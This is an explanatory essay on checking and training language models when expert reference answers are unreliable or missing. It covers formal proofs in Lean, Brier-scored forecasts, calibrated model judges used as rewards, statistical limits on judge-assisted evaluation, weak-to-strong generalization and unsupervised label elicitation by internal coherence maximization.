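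A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check step by step. If the checking software is sound, a proof that passes is valid even if no mathematician can follow it. This makes formal proofs the best remedy when experts can't check the model's work themselves. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. An author who forgets this might ask for a proof that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n. This is false in Lean when n is 0, so a model that fails to prove it hasn't made a mistake. An author can also accidentally include assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could then "prove" the theorem without solving the real problem.

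Forecasts can be scored without a human reference answer, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, an expert gives it 60%, and the event happens, the model scores 0.09 and the expert 0.16.

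One outcome says little about who is the better forecaster. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, the model always says 70%, and the expert always says 60%. The model does better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't, so its average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09 per question, so the expected advantage would reach twice its standard error only with around 340 independent questions. Forecasts about the next decade also take a decade to check, so they are useless for training a model this year.

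Most of the open-ended tasks in earlier sections have no outcome this easy to check. Medical advice affects the patient's health, but so does much else, and the effect may take years to appear. A summary can be partly checked by what readers learn from it. Researchers could give readers either the expert's or the model's summary of the bridge closure and ask whether they can cross on 12 May. Only the model's summary includes the dates they need to answer. But whoever writes the questions decides which information counts, much as the author of a rubric does.

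### Judging without seeing the reference

When there is no outcome to check, a language model can judge an answer without a reference. This keeps it from copying a reference's mistakes, but it has to work out for itself whether the answer is right.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether such a judge could replace the answer key in reinforcement learning. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a response and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. It does this twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and averages the results. A formula then adjusts the average p, because language models are often overconfident:

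reward = σ(1.036 × ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556)

For example, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose the two constants using 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. The method therefore still needs some trusted labels, though not for the questions the policy trains on.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems, and repeated the training with different rewards. A separate set of runs used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 afterwards:

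| Reward | Trained on all problems | Trained on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% | – |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus the judge's credit for partial progress | – | 75.7% |

On the full set, the judge did as well as the key, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.75 to +1.5 points. On hard problems, it did 1.2 points worse than the key. That gap isn't statistically significant, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower near the end of training, at 19.6% with the judge and 23.0% with the key.

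The judge had become overconfident on the hard problems. On average it gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. In these runs the reward also included credit for the share of a solution that came before its first error. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller gap gives the policy a weaker push towards correct answers. They suggest recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

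The judge was also less reliable on tasks that people would normally check by running a test. When its raw probability that a program was correct exceeded 90%, the program was correct only 74% of the time. A model that reads code without running it can easily miss an unusual input that makes the program fail.

These results come from one training run per reward. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one trained model twice, it scored 74.85% and 73.90%, so small differences mean little. More importantly, the judge was about 15 times larger than the policy. The experiment shows that a strong judge can teach a weak model without an answer key, but a developer whose model is already better than its references may have no stronger judge to use. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the official key for the final scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether the judge rewarded correct answers that disagreed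 with the key.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

A developer can also use an imperfect judge to get a more precise accuracy estimate from a small number of expert labels. In prediction-powered inference, the judge marks a large set of answers, and both the judge and experts mark a small random sample. Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, it accepts 81% and the experts accept 90%. The judge is 9 points too strict on those 400, so the developer adds 9 points to the 82% and estimates the model's accuracy at 91%. If the experts' labels are correct, this estimate is right on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

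*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 answers right, so 100 are wrong. A judge that is right at most 90% of the time makes at least 100 mistakes on these answers. If it catches x of the 100 wrong answers, it misses 100 − x, so at least x of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. At least half of its rejections are therefore mistaken.

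The number of labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. With unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased estimate makes each expert label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. For two yes/no quantities, ρ² is the product of two differences:

- the chance that an answer is wrong if the judge rejects it, minus the chance that it is wrong if the judge accepts it
- the chance that the judge rejects a wrong answer, minus the chance that it rejects a correct one

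For a judge that does better than guessing, both differences are positive. The first can't exceed 1/2, because at least half of the rejections are mistaken, and the second can't exceed 1. So ρ² is at most 1/2, and each label is worth at most two.

In this example, the best possible judge would catch all 100 wrong answers and also reject 100 of the 900 correct ones. Then ρ² = 0.5 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.44, and each expert label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. With 400 expert labels, the developer would get an estimate as precise as one from 720 labels without the judge. That is a useful reduction, but the developer would still need more than half as many expert labels as before.

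The condition is about the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, which can be higher than the accuracy of its own answers to the questions. On a multiple-choice test, a judge that picks a wrong option will still correctly reject a different wrong option. If this makes its verdicts more accurate than the model's answers, the limit doesn't apply. But Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

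Grading models with a weaker, uncorrected judge can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and every model is right whenever the judge is. A model then disagrees with the judge only where the model is right and the judge is wrong. A model with 85% accuracy therefore agrees with the judge on 95% of the questions, while one with 95% accuracy agrees on only 85% and ranks lower. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the ranking changed greatly when Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models against answers from Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate on the MMLU test.

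Even a judge that usually agrees with experts can rank models wrongly. If its verdicts are right 85% of the time, it could score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of the two is certain to be right only if they differ by more than 30 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and can let them vary between parts of the test. As with noise-corrected rewards, the developer needs reliable information about these rates. Labels for easy answers may not provide it, because a judge can be well calibrated on a full set of problems but overconfident on the hard ones.

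### Training on labels from a weaker teacher

The limit on judges applies to measuring a model. Training is different, because a model can learn from thousands of labels at once and may end up more accurate than the labels themselves. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors and trained a stronger model on its labels. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

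(student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

If a teacher is 60% accurate, a student trained on its labels might reach 70%. If the student would have reached 80% with true labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues found that students usually beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance after training on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level, with an extra loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers.

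A student can outperform its teacher when the teacher's mistakes look random to it, because the simplest pattern that fits the labels is then the correct one. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a capable student can learn that pattern too, as reward models do when every label favours the expert. The measure also requires true labels for its upper end, so researchers can calculate it only on tasks for which they already have a reliable answer key.

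### Training on the model's own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. It gives each set of labels the score

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log-probabilities. I counts contradictions between labels, and the constant α sets the balance between the two. For example, labelling both "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112" as true counts as a contradiction. Without this second term, the method could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

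ICM typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the model predict its label from the labels assigned so far, and resolves any resulting contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search goes on. The model then trains on the final labels.

The strongest evidence comes from a task on which the model is much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it has to pick the one the man wrote. Five human annotators were about 60% accurate on a sample of the test set, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate. With ICM, the model reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with the true labels. If the annotators are treated as the weak teacher in Burns and colleagues' terms, ICM recovered the whole gap between their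 accuracy and the accuracy reached with true labels, without using the annotators' labels.

Training on ICM's labels also matched training on true labels on a test of common misconceptions and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it beat training on the dataset's human labels, which came from one annotator per pair. The test labels for Alpaca were still human judgments, decided by majority vote among four annotators.

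Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared this assistant with one trained using Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so the comparison depends on how that model scores answers.

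The main objection is that consistent labels can still be false. A set of labels scores highly if the model can predict it well, so a misconception the model has learned thoroughly can score higher than a fact it hasn't learned. ICM can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't correct the model's consistent errors. Agreement among several models is only a partial check, because models often make the same mistakes.

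Labels can also consistently follow the wrong criterion. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, arbitrarily preferring the poem that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing because nothing in the task revealed their preference. This was an extreme case, but a company's standard for a good report may also contain requirements that a model cannot infer from the reports alone.

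In these experiments, the researchers could tell whether ICM had found the intended concept because they had labels to compare its output with. This check is harder for moral questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to three sets of moral judgments and noted that competing moral frameworks make it difficult to construct a ground truth. One consistent set of labels might allow a lie that prevents serious harm, and another might forbid all lies. ICM would choose whichever set was more predictable to the model, and people would have to read some of the labels to find out which.
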